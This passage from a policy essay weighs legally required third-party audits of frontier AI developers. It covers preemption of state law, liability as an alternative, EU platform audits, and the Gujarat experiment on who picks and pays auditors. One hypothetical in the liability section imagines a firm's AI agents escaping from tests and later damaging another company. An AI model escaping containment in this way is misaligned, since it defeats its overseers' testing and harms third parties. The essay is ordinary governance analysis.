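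Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Illinois legislators could be tempted to do the same before the state's first audits in 2028.

Congress can override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an early draft of the federal bill would have done so for three years. The July text bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

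In November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. It may be hard to tell which audit law is stronger. A company with revenue of $600 million a year that has spent $800 million on AI over three years would be covered by the Illinois Act but not by the federal bill. However, the federal bill has larger fines and requires auditors to have access to staff. A court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

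In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to outlast the midterm elections, although a federal standard has become possible. The Illinois Act stands for now, and developers would be unwise to assume that Congress will override it.

### Arguments over a mandate

The best argument for requiring audits by law is that voluntary audits happen on the company's terms. Anthropic and G42 both promised compliance reviews, but neither appears to have published a result. Under the Illinois Act, they would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This could matter to the public, since 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

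A mandate also puts competitors on equal terms. If Larkfield alone lets auditors delay its launches, it loses customers to companies that don't. If every company has to undergo an audit, Larkfield loses fewer customers by being honest with its auditors. This holds only if the audits are equally strict, and a company that chooses its own auditor can still gain an advantage by finding a lenient one.

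Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of these companies. The smallest developer covered by the FRONTIER bill spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3% to that spending. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in the short term. If there are too few good auditors in 2028, companies will hire whoever is available to meet the legal deadline.

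Opponents can also argue that a mandate would lock in bad methods. Once a law firm has approved a checklist, a company takes a legal risk by trying something better. The sceptics' worry about box-ticking is also stronger when audits are compulsory, since a company that doesn't want an audit will do the minimum. The FRONTIER bill partly avoids this by letting each assessor propose its own methods and by revoking the licences of assessors whose methods become obsolete. The Illinois Act has no such arrangement, but it specifies little about method, so auditors are free to improve theirs.

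The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit but is overstated so far, since only one state requires an audit. The industry group CCIA wants a single national rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, and the FRONTIER bill's sponsors make the same case in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Latham & Watkins thinks developers that comply in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for the parts of the Illinois law that overlap. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal regime if that regime's audits and incident reporting are at least roughly as strict. It would be wasteful for ten states to each require a different audit, but they could agree to accept the same report.

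### Could lawsuits do the same work?

A legislature could let courts punish companies that cause harm instead of requiring audits. For example, in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, California seeks civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (an order to remove a hazard).

A lawsuit has some advantages over an audit. Lawyers can question executives under oath and obtain emails that an auditor never saw. OpenAI can't choose the judge. And the threat of being sued applies to every danger, including those that no framework mentions.

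But the suit came four months after the break-in. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell described the conditions under which liability is likely to fail, and two of them fit catastrophic AI risk closely. One is that the company can't pay for the harm. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion in damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The other is that the company may never face a successful suit. If someone uses Larkfield's model to make a weapon, investigators may be unable to show which model helped or how much.

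Shavell also thought liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, as AI developers do. This is a good reason to keep liability, but not to rely on it alone. Liability and audits can also reinforce each other. If an auditor told Larkfield in March that its agents were escaping from tests, and Larkfield did nothing before they damaged another company in July, a court would find it much easier to call Larkfield negligent. Larkfield's lawyers know this, and may urge it not to ask questions whose answers would look bad in court. If the law required the audit, Larkfield could not skip it for that reason.

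### Early experience with platform audits in Europe

The EU already requires risk audits of some large technology companies. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check, among other things, whether the company has taken reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against risks such as the spread of illegal content. They therefore check more than whether the company has kept its own promises.

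The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify rejecting them, and it must later publish the audit report and its response. Most of the first reports came out in late 2024.

Several large platforms received a negative overall opinion, so the audits were not whitewashes. But failing a single duty is enough to produce a negative opinion. Readers therefore have to go through hundreds of pages to find out whether the failure concerned a badly designed complaint form or a serious danger to children.

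The first round also confirmed the worry about missing standards. Nobody had agreed on what "effective" meant, so auditors often relied on benchmarks the platforms had set themselves. Auditors sometimes gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although people most wanted to know about those. An AI auditor could be just as cautious about the Hugging Face break-in while California's lawsuit continues.

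The Commission found its first major case without the audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports came out. The audits may still have led platforms to fix smaller problems, but there is no group of similar platforms without audits to compare them with.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Better evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required polluting factories to have outside firms audit their emissions, and the factories chose and paid those firms. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

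Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants without warning the auditors, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

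Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, like Larkfield's suspicious run of scores of 18 and 19 when its limit was 20. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Some auditors worked in both groups of plants during the same period, and they reported more truthfully where the plant didn't choose or pay them, so incompetence doesn't explain their less truthful reports.

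Emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants with the new system compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is unusually good evidence that an audit can change what a company does, because plants were randomly assigned to the better audits and the researchers measured the pollution themselves.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment without back-checks might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy. The changes also worked in a place where the regulator could impose severe penalties on heavy polluters, including closing their plants. Truthful reports about Larkfield would achieve less if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine.

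The biggest difference is what the auditors measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two experts might honestly disagree about whether Larkfield's advisory group has enough authority. Back-checks would therefore work best on the parts of a governance audit that someone can repeat, such as checking whether the biology filter was on or when an approval arrived, and auditors would have the least excuse for misreporting those facts.

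A fairly small number of rechecks could catch a dishonest auditor. Suppose an auditor falsely reports five failed controls as working, and a second team rechecks each control with a probability of 20%. The chance that it rechecks at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. With ten false reports, the chance rises to 89%.

### Who should choose?

The Illinois Act, the White House accord and the Digital Services Act all let the company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. The FRONTIER bill would too, although the company would have to choose its adequacy assessor from a licensed list. The bill allows something like a back-check, because officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. The bill doesn't require a different assessor for this, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

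After the Enron scandal, Congress adopted a compromise for financial audits of public companies. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a public board inspects auditors' work. An AI developer could already let its independent directors hire its auditor. This would help when managers want a lenient auditor and directors want a strict one, but directors also gain from a successful launch, so they may prefer a lenient auditor too.

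If the government chooses the auditor, an administration could send a friendly one to a company it likes and a hostile one to a company that has criticised it. Drawing the auditor at random from a licensed pool protects against biased selection by either the company or the government.

Because so few firms are qualified, the draw would sometimes have very few to choose from. If four firms can audit a frontier developer and two of them already test Larkfield's models or share staff with it, the draw would be between the other two. Even so, neither would owe the job to Larkfield or fear that Larkfield would replace it. Appointing the chosen firm for three years would give it time to learn how the company works.

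Central payment would be fairly simple to arrange in Illinois, which will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and have the state pay the auditors. The state could set aside some of the money for a second team to recheck the auditors' work. Legislators have until January 2028 to make this change before the first audits are due.
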